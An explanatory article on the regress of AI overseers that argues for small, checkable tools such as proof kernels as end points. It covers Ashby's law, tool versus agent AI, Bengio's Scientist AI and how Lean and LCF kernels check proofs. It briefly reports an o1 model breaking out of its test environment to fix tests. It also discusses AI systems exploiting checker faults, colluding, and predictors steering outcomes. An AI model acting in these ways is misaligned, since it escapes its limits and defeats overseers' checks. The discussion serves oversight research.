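# Non-agentic and formally checkable tools as end points of AI oversight

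## Why oversight by AI assistants leads to a regress

Oversight of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means judging its output and stopping or correcting it when the output is wrong. This is ordinary supervision as long as the supervisor can read the work and recognise mistakes in it. Scalable oversight is the research field for cases where the supervisor cannot. The study *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the field's aim as protocols that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.

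Most proposals for AI oversight give the overseer an AI assistant. The assistant needs oversight too, because it can miss a fault as easily as the system it checks can make one. Its good conduct is usually a trained disposition, a tendency produced by training that nobody wrote down or can find by inspecting the design. A second assistant can monitor the first, but the same doubt applies to the second and to any later one, which creates the oversight regress.

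One possible way to end the regress is to end the chain of overseers with a non-agentic tool, which computes a fixed kind of output and does not choose its outputs for their effects. Candidates include programs that check mathematical proofs, programs that verify or analyse other programs, and instruments that read information from a neural network's internal computations. Whether such tools can end the regress depends on how reliable they are and how much of an overseer's work they can do.

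### From too much work to work that is too hard

The volume of code is already a problem for human reviewers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They also measured human review in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI use, but their comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the 2024 level for those changes and to 36% for changes with traces of AI use. Comments are a rough measure of attention, since cleaner code would also attract fewer of them, and open-source projects may not reflect practice at the leading laboratories. But people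 inside those laboratories describe the same trend. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, as saying there is "really no choice but to ask another astra" to read what the first has produced. Astra is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, so one AI is already being used to check another, which is the first step of the regress.

Several research designs address the harder case, in which a task is too difficult for a person to evaluate unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites the main theoretical result: if both sides play optimally, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Iterated amplification, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes,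 splits a hard evaluation into smaller ones that a person can supervise. Recursive reward modelling trains models to predict human preferences, then uses them to judge stronger models. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the result as a hierarchy of evaluators that ultimately rests on human judgement.

In all of these designs, a person is at one end of the chain and trained models do much of the work in between. These designs may well extend what a person can judge, but the practical evidence is thin. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* calls the evidence for debate primarily theoretical. *The Oversight Game* reports a finding that weak language models can judge strong ones in some settings but fail when the capability gap is too large. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production.

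### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety explains why an overseer needs help. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication), stated it in the 1950s. Under this law, a controller can keep outcomes uniform only to the extent that it has different responses for different disturbances.

The law is a matter of counting. Take a table with one row for each disturbance and one column for each response, and write in each cell the outcome of that pairing. A disturbance picks the row, and the controller, seeing it, picks the column. The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so that one response never sends two different disturbances to the same outcome. The number of different outcomes then cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. With V for the logarithm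 of a number of possibilities, the division becomes a subtraction:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

Suppose that a piece of software can be faulty in 1,024 ways (10 bits, in base-2 logarithms) and that its reviewer knows 16 repairs (4 bits). At least one repair must then be used for 64 or more of the faults. Under the condition, applying the same repair to different faults gives different results, so those faults lead to at least 64 different outcomes, or 6 bits. No way of choosing among the 16 repairs can reduce that number. For every fault to end in the single outcome "working software", the reviewer would need 1,024 repairs.

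An assistant can increase the number of repairs available. If the reviewer and assistant together can make 256 different repairs (8 bits), the minimum drops to 4 outcomes. But the assistant's own failures count as disturbances. If it has eight possible states, seven of them faulty, and each can occur with any of the 1,024 faults, the disturbances amount to 13 bits and the minimum goes back up to 32 outcomes. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that an assistant can be useful and still increase the amount of oversight needed.

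The law applies to real oversight only as far as its condition holds. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online Principia Cybernetica Web, subtracts a further term, K, for buffering, which is whatever reduces variety without the controller making a choice. If each repair in the example gave the same result for every fault in a group of eight, K would be 3 bits and the minimum would be 8 outcomes instead of 64. The popular version of the law, that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces, leaves out K and does not hold in general. The entry's counterexample is a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. Rejecting faulty work outright, whatever the fault, may be another exception.

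This matters because writers on AI governance sometimes claim more than Ashby's law supports. *The CASE Framework* (2026) argues that the variety of AI agents' behaviour grows combinatorially while human variety is fixed, so that unaided oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially". That conclusion also requires the condition on the table, which growth in the variety of agents' behaviour does not establish. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) is more careful and describes its use of Ashby as an application, not an information-theoretic proof. Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law a limited tautology that can lead designers to overlook effective controllers. He is right that the law is not an empirical discovery, but it is still useful as a counting argument. It shows that where different faults need different remedies, a person with too few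 remedies must leave some faults uncorrected or get help.

Ashby also described how a person can gain capacity in stages. Someone who keeps a water bath at a steady temperature by hand might make 100 corrections a day, or 36,500 in a year, each a choice between warmer and cooler. Building a thermostat might take the equivalent of 1,000 such choices, and the thermostat then makes the corrections automatically. This saves work only if the person can judge the thermostat once. An AI assistant saves its overseer much less work, or none, if its conduct on the next task does not follow from anything the overseer has inspected.

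### The three forms of a chain

A chain of overseers can go on indefinitely, repeat an overseer, or stop. Philosophers have long known a similar problem with justifying beliefs, because a questioner can ask for the reason behind each reason. Klein's *Infinitism* describes the same three possibilities for a chain of reasons, and *The Regress Problem* presents the difficulty under its ancient name, Agrippa's trilemma. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* matches a school to each possibility: infinitists accept endless chains, some coherentists accept repeating ones, and foundationalists accept chains that end in a basic belief.

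An endless chain is the least promising option for oversight, because each overseer has to spend time and money on its work before it can give a verdict. An infinite series of reasons is different, since infinitists can say that nobody has to recite all of it as long as a further reason is available whenever someone asks for one. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) observes that a finite tower of verifiers always has an uncertified top, while an infinite one never reaches a certified base. The paper derives this from Rice's theorem, by which no single procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. The theorem is a serious obstacle to a supervisor that must judge arbitrary systems, but it does not prevent anyone from proving a property of one particular program or checking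 a proof that somebody else supplies.

In a circular chain, assistants check each other, or a model checks itself. The philosophical objection is that the argument for trusting such a chain assumes what it should establish, and the practical objection is that similar systems make similar mistakes. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) points out that self-verification cannot detect the errors a model makes consistently. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, cites evidence that an AI judge scores a candidate higher when the candidate's mistakes resemble the judge's own. His formal model also gives a reason to expect little from adding similar monitors. An evaluator that cannot distinguish two inputs must treat them alike, so an extra monitor refines an evaluation only if it separates inputs that no existing monitor separates. Agreement among many checkers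 therefore has some value, but how much depends on how different their errors are.

The remaining option is to stop somewhere, and the objection to this is that the stopping point is arbitrary. Foundationalists answer that a basic belief has some property that does not depend on further reasons, such as having been produced by a reliable faculty. An end point for oversight must likewise offer grounds for trust that do not come from another overseer of the same kind. People who stake a decision on a tool also need to be able to examine those grounds, whereas some foundationalist accounts require only that a faculty be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is.

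*A self-verifying theorem prover* gives an example of such grounds. The prover starts from a proof checker, Level 1, that accepts only the most primitive steps of reasoning and is simple enough for people to establish its soundness by ordinary review. Levels 2 to 11 are more capable checkers. Each comes with a proof that anything it accepts also has a Level 1 proof, and the checker one level below can check that proof, so trusting Level 11 requires trusting only Level 1.

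Some authors deny that such tools end the regress. Mahran holds that all evaluators, including human reviewers, are agents with limits of their own, so the series has no privileged end point. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), a polemic against automated proof-solving, argues that anyone who relies on the proof assistant Lean (software for writing and checking formal proofs) must still trust both the language model's reasoning and the version of Lean that ran the check. Users don't have to trust the model's reasoning, because a proof checker examines the proof and not the process that produced it. They do have to trust the version of Lean, and faults in Lean have let invalid proofs through. A good stopping point replaces an open series of overseers with a finite list of components that people can read, test and build a second time, though this falls short of certainty.

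### Finding an answer and checking it

Such a component can be simple because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 takes 23 attempts if you try the prime numbers in turn, but checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication. The gap widens as the numbers grow. For a product of two 100-digit primes, long multiplication needs about 10,000 products of single digits, while trying primes in turn would mean going through more than 10^96 of them. There are better ways to factor, but with every method known for ordinary computers, the work still grows far faster than it does for multiplication. A person can therefore accept factors from an assistant without knowing whether the assistant is trustworthy, because multiplying the factors shows whether they are correct.

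The advantage depends on the question. If the assistant correctly reports that 8,053 is prime, the overseer has no factors to multiply and must try all 24 primes up to 89 or ask for another kind of evidence. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, argues that checking is easy only where a quick, bounded check exists. For unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments, it says, checking takes nearly as much competence as producing the work, and these are the tasks for which AI help is most tempting. The paper includes reading an ordinary proof in this category. Writing the proof in a formal language lets a machine quickly check that every step is correct, but does not establish that the theorem is the one people wanted.

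In the terminology of checking tools, the factor pair 83 and 97 is a certificate, which means evidence, delivered with an answer, that a simpler program can check. The checker here is a program that takes a number and a proposed pair, and accepts if both are whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is that number.

A checker is sound if it never accepts something false, and complete if it never rejects something it should accept. A program that rejects everything is sound but useless. In oversight, a wrong acceptance is more serious than a wrong rejection because it may go unnoticed, whereas a wrong rejection wastes work but usually gets noticed.

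The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the verdict to be reliable. For the factor checker, it includes the multiplication routine, the compiler that translated the program and the processor that runs it. For a proof assistant, it includes the kernel, the small program that alone decides whether to accept a proof.

A specification states formally what a program or proof is supposed to establish. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) separates the claim a person makes, the artefact a tool runs on, and the verdict the tool returns. Even a reliable tool ensures only that the verdict is correct for the artefact, not that the artefact matches the claim. For example, the checker above would accept 5 × 6 for 30 even if the user wanted prime factors. That verdict would be correct, because the specification doesn't require the factors to be prime.

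## What makes a tool non-agentic, and what that rules out

A checking tool can deserve trust for two reasons. It may be non-agentic, and so have no aims that could influence its verdicts. Or people may be able to check it, by reading the program or by examining evidence for each answer. These properties are easy to confuse because the kernel of a proof assistant has both, but many other tools have only one.

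*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in the world to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a classifier trained only to fit its probabilities to observations is not. In this account, agency also requires affordances, which are the actions open to a system, and intelligence, which is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. All three come in degrees, and the paper argues that a system needs all three to pose a serious risk of escaping human control.

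| | No aims | Has or may have aims |
|---|---|---|
| **People can check the whole program** | Proof kernel | Short chess program |
| **People can check an answer that comes with a certificate** | Large SMT solver | AI agent that delivers a certificate with its answer |
| **People can check neither** | Linear probe | Language model used as a judge |

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether a set of logical conditions on numbers, arrays and other data can all hold at once. A large solver has too much code for anyone to review in full, but if it reports that the conditions can hold, it can also supply values that a simpler program can check against them.

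A linear probe is a borderline case. It multiplies a neural network's internal values by fixed weights, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold. Anyone can repeat this calculation, but the weights do not show whether a probe for deception, for example, tracks deception or something that merely accompanied it in the training examples.

Whether a language model is agentic depends partly on its training. According to *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a model that has only learned to predict human text is not goal-directed as a predictor, but further training on instructions or rewards can easily make it goal-directed. The software around the model can do the same. Models that serve as judges have usually had this further training.

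Checkability helps an overseer more than a lack of aims does. A probe has no aims, but it can still give a wrong reading that nobody notices. When an agent supplies the factors of a number, the overseer can multiply them and catch any error, whatever the agent's aims. But a certificate covers only the property it certifies. If the specification does not forbid copying, an agent asked for a program that sorts a list could deliver one that provably sorts the list and also sends a copy elsewhere.

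### The design features and the failures they remove

| Design feature | Failure it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | The tool takes on a task that nobody gave it | The function is the wrong one for the purpose |
| No memory between runs | The tool pursues a plan across many verdicts | The input carries the history, or a cue that changes the verdict |
| No actions in the world | The tool does harm directly | People act on a wrong verdict |
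| Determinism | A rejected input passes on a second attempt | The same error recurs every time |
| Small size | A fault escapes review because there is too much code to read | The compiler or the hardware is faulty |
| Published rules | Nobody outside can tell whether a verdict was right | The rules themselves are wrong |

A fixed function, a lack of memory and a lack of actions each limit a tool's agency. Determinism, small size and published rules make a tool checkable but do not remove its aims. For example, a chess program can play the same move in the same position every time and still be playing to win.

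Even a tool with all six features can become part of an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could build an agent from a predictor with no memory by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carrying out each answer and feeding the results back in. The predictor would not change, but the loop around it would have a goal, a memory and the power to act. A kernel is harder to use this way because it returns only "accept" or "reject", though a program that keeps generating proofs until the kernel accepts one is a simple case of such a loop.

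### Whether AI can remain a tool

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a critique of the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. One of his objections, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute seemed to neglect the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. *Tools versus agents* gives his definitions. Both tools and agents calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the likely intermediate outcomes and the alternatives, while an agent carries out the action.

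The main difficulty is that a tool runs the same search as an agent, so it can find the same dangerous plan. In an example from *Tools versus agents*, an AI asked to prevent human suffering finds two plans, killing all humans and curing every disease. A reader would reject the killing at once, but might not recognise the harm in a plan with thousands of technical steps. *Tools want to become agents* adds that the most effective plan may be to use the AI itself as an agent, because it is the most capable resource its controller has. These objections are strong against a general planning tool but have little force against a proof kernel, which does not search for plans.

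In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen replied to the tool proposal by arguing that agents will beat tools in both intelligence and economic value, so people who start with tools will have reasons to turn them into agents. He has largely been right about what companies want to build. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the Scientist AI work, told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible". *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, goes further and claims that training AI systems to be effective tends to make them behave like agents, whether or not their makers want it. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

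The argument that economic pressure turns tools into agents is much weaker for systems that check work than for systems that do it. A proof-checking kernel that acted without being asked would be a worse kernel, and nobody would pay more for it. Economic pressure could still harm oversight, because a company in a hurry may replace a slow formal check with a language model's opinion. The checker would still be non-agentic, but it would check fewer decisions.

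*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the assumption that very capable AI must be a single mind pursuing its own goals. In Drexler's model, general capability comes from many AI services, including services that develop new ones, and agents are products for particular jobs. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), whose author had discussed the model with Drexler, took the ideas seriously but remained sceptical of many of the conclusions.

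The most serious problem for Drexler's model is that services can behave as an agent when someone connects them so that one proposes plans, another predicts their results and another carries them out. Bengio and colleagues also warn that narrow AI systems could collude. A defender of the model can answer that connections between services are easier to inspect than goals inside one large network, and that a checker can be placed between planning and action. This is a good reason to build systems in parts, but doing so helps only if the checker does not share the faults of the services around it.

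### Scientist AI

Scientist AI is an attempt to build an overseer that is as capable as an agent but has no goals. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded, is developing it. The system takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. It keeps no memory between questions. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if that probability was too high.

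The design is meant to keep goals out of the system at two points, the first of which is the training data. People write with purposes, and a system that learns to continue their text may learn to imitate those purposes. LawZero therefore wants to attribute claims to their sources, a step called contextualisation. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain person wrote that the Earth is flat. The record is true even though the claim is false, and the system has to work out the probability of the claim from all the evidence.

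The other point is the training signal, which *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) requires to be consequence-invariant. This means that training never favours one version of the predictor over another because of the effects of its predictions, though the predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. The requirement addresses a danger listed in Gwern's essay, that question-answering systems might make the world simpler or more controlled to make questions easier to answer.

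In the paper's example, a number z starts at 0 and moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences the direction. A predictor steering z to 5 would push it upwards from both −3 and 3. Consequence invariance forbids this, because any push at 3 must have an equal and opposite push at −3. A predictor that always pushes z back towards 0 still satisfies consequence invariance, so the requirement rules out many forms of steering but not all.

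Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the probability of this:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Here R is the share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same training error, taken at the error level where that share is largest. C is the most that training can multiply the share by. For illustration, if R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper acknowledges that neither R nor C is directly computable in practice. Testing could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but could not by itself show that R is small.

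The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the paper's example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to wrongly approve 100 critical messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. But errors in a trained network often have a common cause. If a single blind spot, such as a failure to recognise slow manipulation, produced all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1%. According to the paper, its theorem does not assume independence, but the caveat in an appendix is that dangerous predictors may not be rare if the harmful errors barely affect the training error. The theorem is therefore only as strong as its assumptions about R and C. This is easy to miss in LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which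 announces a "formal safety case".

Another problem is eliciting latent knowledge, which means making a model's answers reflect what it has internally represented. A network might produce sensible explanations while something in its weights distorts its safety judgments. The paper argues that such a distortion would either appear in the explanations, which people can inspect, or need the same rare pattern of coordinated errors. It acknowledges that this is only a partial solution. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* summarizes a talk by Bengio and gives a more modest version of the intended guarantee, that the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie.

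In the table of tools above, Scientist AI would go next to the linear probe, because it would have no aims and people would have no practical way to check the whole program. Its lack of aims would also be a disposition learned in training. People could examine the argument that training produces this disposition, which is better than having to trust another assistant, but they could not confirm the result by reading the network as they can read a kernel. The paper says that consequence-invariant training is difficult to certify from outside behaviour. It also sets requirements for contextualisation but gives no finished algorithm, so there is not yet a complete system to test.

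### Honest errors and exploited errors

A tool deceives strategically if it gives a wrong verdict because of what that verdict will bring about. A tool without aims cannot do this, but that rules out only deception that originates in the tool. A programmer can plant a fault that makes a checker accept a particular false proof, and the checker then serves the programmer's aims without having any of its own. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 argument leaves out a similar case, in which someone designs the training data so that even an honest predictor steers people towards harm.

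The paper's argument also doesn't cover mistakes caused by a lack of data or computing power. Even if every verdict is accurate, the released answers can together lead to a bad result. The proposed guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm (the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm) by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, ten answers that each add 0.4 would all pass. If their effects added up, the log-odds would rise by 4, and a 1% risk of harm would become about 36%. The paper recognises this problem and treats a limit on the total risk as a separate assumption.

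Errors become much more dangerous when another system searches for them. Suppose a proof checker accepts every valid proof and, by chance, one in a million invalid ones. If half of the proofs it receives are valid, only about one acceptance in a million is wrong. Now suppose an AI system tries a problem so hard that only one attempt in a billion is valid. In a billion attempts, the checker will accept about one valid proof and 1,000 invalid ones, so an accepted proof has only about a 0.1% chance of being valid. Repeated attempts are enough to cause this, even if neither program deceives anyone, and a system that has learned where the fault is will not need many. An error rate measured on ordinary work is therefore a poor guide to how a checker will perform against a system optimised to pass it.

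Bengio and colleagues (2025) say that Scientist AI, when used as a guardrail, must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. The 2026 safety argument does not cover questions designed to mislead the predictor, though according to the paper the design should give some protection. *AI Safety* (2026) therefore treats Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification and operational controls. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the predictor to the limited but trustworthy verifier in a proof system, which can use a powerful prover's advice without trusting it. The comparison only partly holds, because the verifier's rules limit what any prover can get past it, whereas a more capable system may be able to distort the predictor's estimate. A proof kernel does not have to be as capable as the system it checks, but that system must supply every step in a form the kernel can test. The kernel's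 safety then depends on whether its rules are sound and its code follows them.

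## How a small kernel checks a proof

People who prove a theorem in Lean usually write a short text, which other programs expand into a complete formal proof for the kernel to check. These programs are much larger than the kernel, but a fault in them should not let a false theorem through, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

### From source text to verdict

The statement "A implies (B implies A)" holds for any statements A and B, because A stays true when B is added to it. In Lean, the theorem and its proof look like this:

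```
theorem keep (A B : Prop) : A → (B → A) := by
  intro a
  intro b
  exact a
```

The first line names the theorem "keep" and states it. `Prop` is Lean's name for the type of all statements. The other lines are tactics, which are commands that change the remaining goal. `intro a` assumes A, calls the assumption a, and leaves "B implies A" as the goal. `intro b` assumes B and leaves A. `exact a` proves this goal with the assumption a. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, compares this to a game in which the tactics are moves.

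The elaborator, the part of Lean that turns source text into formal language, runs the tactics and assembles a proof term, which is a complete proof in the kernel's language. Here it is a single line:

```
fun (A B : Prop) (a : A) (b : B) => a
```

The kernel checks this term against the formal statement and accepts or rejects it. The tactics never reach the kernel, however complicated they are. For example, de Moura describes a tactic called `grind` that combines several automatic solvers and can replace dozens of manual steps, but its output is still an ordinary proof term.

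| Stage | What it produces | Does the verdict depend on trusting it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | A statement and instructions for proving it | People must read the statement but can ignore the instructions |
| Elaborator | The formal statement and the proof term | For the statement, yes; for the proof, no |
| Tactics | Parts of the proof term | No |
| Proof term | Every step of the proof | No, because the kernel checks it |
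| Kernel | Acceptance or rejection | Yes |
| Display and axiom report | What the user reads | Yes |

A faulty tactic normally produces a term that the kernel rejects, which wastes the user's time but does no other harm. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers, says that users can avoid trusting tactics and the elaborator entirely only if they export the proof to a file and check it with a separate program. In everyday use, people also rely on the rest of Lean to pass each proof to the kernel and record the result correctly.

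A fault in Lambda Lab, a teaching program, shows why the final check matters. According to *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, from the documentation of a related program, Peano Lab, an audit in 2026 found four defects that together let Lambda Lab report a proof as finished when it was not. The program had relied on its tactic layer to report success. The repair added a check of the finished proof, and Peano Lab now compares every finished proof with a separately stored copy of the original statement, in case a faulty tactic has replaced the goal with an easier one.

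### Statements as types and proofs as terms

In programming, a type describes what kind of value an expression has. For example, 7 has the type "natural number". Lean's logic treats a statement as a type and a proof of it as a term of that type, which is called the Curry–Howard correspondence. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (Koomullil, 2026) states the rule that if a term t has type P, then t is a valid proof of P. A false statement is a type with no terms.

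Under this correspondence, a proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. A proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. Checking a proof therefore means working out the type of a term, much as compilers do with ordinary programs.

The term for "keep" is short enough to check by hand. Barendregt and Wiedijk, in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, list the rules of predicate logic on a single page, and this proof needs two of them. The start rule says that any statement in a list of assumptions follows from that list. Implication introduction says that if Y follows from a list of assumptions together with X, then "X implies Y" follows from the list alone. The check works from the inside of the term outwards:

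| Part of the term | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | Start rule | A follows from the assumptions A and B |
| `fun (b : B) => a` | Implication introduction | "B implies A" follows from the assumption A |
| `fun (a : A) => fun (b : B) => a` | Implication introduction | "A implies (B implies A)" follows from no assumptions |

In Lean's version of these rules, the kernel looks up the type of the variable `a`, then works out the type of each function around it. Two more steps of the same kind cover the variables A and B, so the result holds for all statements. The kernel then compares the resulting type with the statement the user claimed, and accepts the proof because they match.

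If the term ended in `b` instead of `a`, every step would still follow the rules, but the term would prove "A implies (B implies B)". The kernel would therefore reject it as a proof of "keep".

The comparison can require calculation as well as matching symbols. For example, the kernel may have to calculate 2 + 2 to check a proof that 2 + 2 = 4. *Type Checking in Lean 4* calls this a test of definitional equality, meaning that two expressions count as equal if the kernel's rules of calculation make them the same. The kernel also checks that each new theorem or definition has an unused name and that its stated type is a valid type. New data types must obey further rules, because a badly formed type can introduce a contradiction.

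Barendregt and Wiedijk point out that a program can always determine whether a given formal proof proves a given statement, but no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. However, checking is easy only relative to the length of the proof, and proofs can be very long. *Proofs of Correctness in Mathematics and Industry* (Barendregt, 2007) shows that for some number n, there is a theorem of length n whose shortest proof has a length of at least n^(n!). If n were only 4, that bound would be about 280 trillion.

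### The de Bruijn criterion

The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn was the main founder of machine proof checking. His system Automath, which Barendregt and Wiedijk date to 1968, had no automation, so users had to supply every detail of a proof. The American computer scientist John McCarthy had described machine proof checking a few years earlier, but Barendregt says McCarthy lacked a formal system that was powerful and convenient enough.

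De Bruijn saw that a program for checking proofs can be much simpler than most software, because it only has to test whether each step follows one of a small number of rules. Barendregt applies this to the regress of tools that check other tools. He says the regress can end only if the last tool has a "basic simplicity".

The de Bruijn criterion has two versions. Barendregt's version requires the checking program to be small enough for a person to verify its code by hand. The version in his paper with Wiedijk requires that a small program can check the system's proofs independently, so the system has to output each proof in full. A proof assistant with a small kernel that discards proofs after checking them can satisfy Barendregt's version but not the other.

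Engineers who designed software for driverless metro trains in Paris had to prove about 25,000 propositions, and they added new derivation rules to their theorem prover to make it more powerful. Barendregt reports that 2% to 5% of the rules added without special care were flawed and led to incorrect statements. If the engineers had written these rules as tactics, each use would have had to produce a proof from the original rules, so a flawed tactic would have failed instead of leading to an incorrect statement.

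*How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (Pollack, 1997) responds to an objection to this approach. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in 1979 that mathematicians come to trust a proof gradually, through discussion and use, whereas people can only accept a machine-checked proof on faith or reject it. Pollack agrees that discussion is valuable but replies that the mathematical community can discuss the checker. Experts can read a simple checker, test it on known examples and write other checkers to compare with it.

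This reply works only if the checker is easier to read than the proofs. Pollack recalls a remark by J Moore, who helped write the prover NQTHM. For years, Moore said, the program was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so anyone who wanted to believe those results would have done better to read the proofs.

### Kernels that do not store proofs

HOL Light and Isabelle use a different design, named after the proof assistant LCF. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that the design began as a way to save memory. In 1972, the computer scientist Robin Milner was working on Stanford LCF, which stored whole proofs on a computer that could address little more than 1 megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, he decided to keep the theorems and discard the steps of their proofs, as a lecturer with a small blackboard erases the early parts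 of a proof to make room for the rest.

To make this safe, Milner used the type system of the programming language. The kernel defines a type called "theorem" and a few functions that can create values of that type, one for each rule of the logic. The language prevents all other code from creating such values. In a simplified system of this kind, a program could prove "A implies (B implies A)" with three function calls:

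| Call | Theorem it returns |
|---|---|
| `assume(A)` | A follows from A |
| `discharge(B, …)` | "B implies A" follows from A |
| `discharge(A, …)` | "A implies (B implies A)" follows from no assumptions |

Each call takes the theorem from the row above, if there is one. The kernel applies the same rules as the hand check, but it applies them while the proof is being built and leaves no proof term at the end. *Extensibility and LCF* explains that users can write any program to search for a proof, because only the primitive rules can create a theorem.

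Paulson favours the LCF design but acknowledges that it produces no certificate that a separate program could check, so an outsider must trust the kernel. The outsider must also trust the programming language to protect the theorem type. Storing proof terms avoids both problems but uses a lot of memory, and Paulson says it is still not difficult to run out on a computer with 32 gigabytes.

 

Stored proofs have a practical advantage for AI oversight, because an overseer can check them with a program that the proof's author never touched. But both designs ignore the source text. Paulson wants people to be able to read that too, since they can discover a wrong definition when the steps of a proof do not follow the expected line of reasoning.

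### How small the kernels are

Peano Lab's checker has 234 lines of Python, but it covers only basic logic and arithmetic. HOL Light's kernel is usually put at about 400 lines of OCaml, and Lean's at about 5,000 lines of C++. These counts are only roughly comparable, because the languages differ and people draw the kernel's boundary in different places. Lean's kernel is larger partly because it has to carry out calculations, check new data types and handle large numbers efficiently.

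Even a 5,000-line kernel is small compared with the mathematical library it checks, which de Moura puts at more than 2.2 million lines for Lean, about 440 times as many. A small kernel is also easier to reimplement. *Type Checking in Lean 4* says that writing a checker takes more than an afternoon but is within reach of amateurs, and Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents one written in Lean itself.

A kernel's small size makes faults easier to find but does not rule them out. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* reports that Lean's kernel accepted a proof of False, a contradiction from which every other statement follows, until developers fixed the fault in July 2026.

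### Axioms and "sorry"

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Axioms* warns that false or conflicting axioms undermine every proof that uses them. Lean provides three standard ones, which the manual describes as known to be consistent:

| Axiom | What it adds |
|---|---|
| `propext` | Two statements that imply each other are equal |
| `Quot.sound` | Objects that a definition groups together become equal, as 1 and 13 do on a 12-hour clock |
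| `Classical.choice` | If a type has at least one member, a proof can use a member without saying how to find it |

Together, these axioms imply the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. Most mathematicians accept this law, but proofs that use it may show that something exists without showing how to construct it. The theorem "keep" does not depend on any of the three axioms.

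The placeholder `sorry` lets people leave a gap in a Lean proof and return to it later. Lean fills the gap with an axiom, `sorryAx`, that can prove anything. Koomullil points out that a proof consisting entirely of `sorry` therefore passes the kernel. The kernel correctly establishes that the statement follows from the axioms, but because `sorryAx` is one of them, passing the check is no evidence that the statement is true.

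The gap may also be far from the theorem people are looking at. According to *Validating a Lean Proof* in The Lean Language Reference, if a main theorem relies on a lemma whose proof is still `sorry`, the editor shows two blue ticks beside the main theorem because its own proof is complete. The command `#print axioms` searches everything the theorem depends on, so its report would include `sorryAx`.

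A kernel's acceptance shows only that a statement follows from certain axioms, so a reader also needs the axiom report, which lists them. Koomullil's system for analysing patents accepts a proof only if it passes the kernel and uses no axioms beyond the standard three. An extra axiom is not always a mistake, but anyone relying on the theorem has to judge whether that axiom is true.

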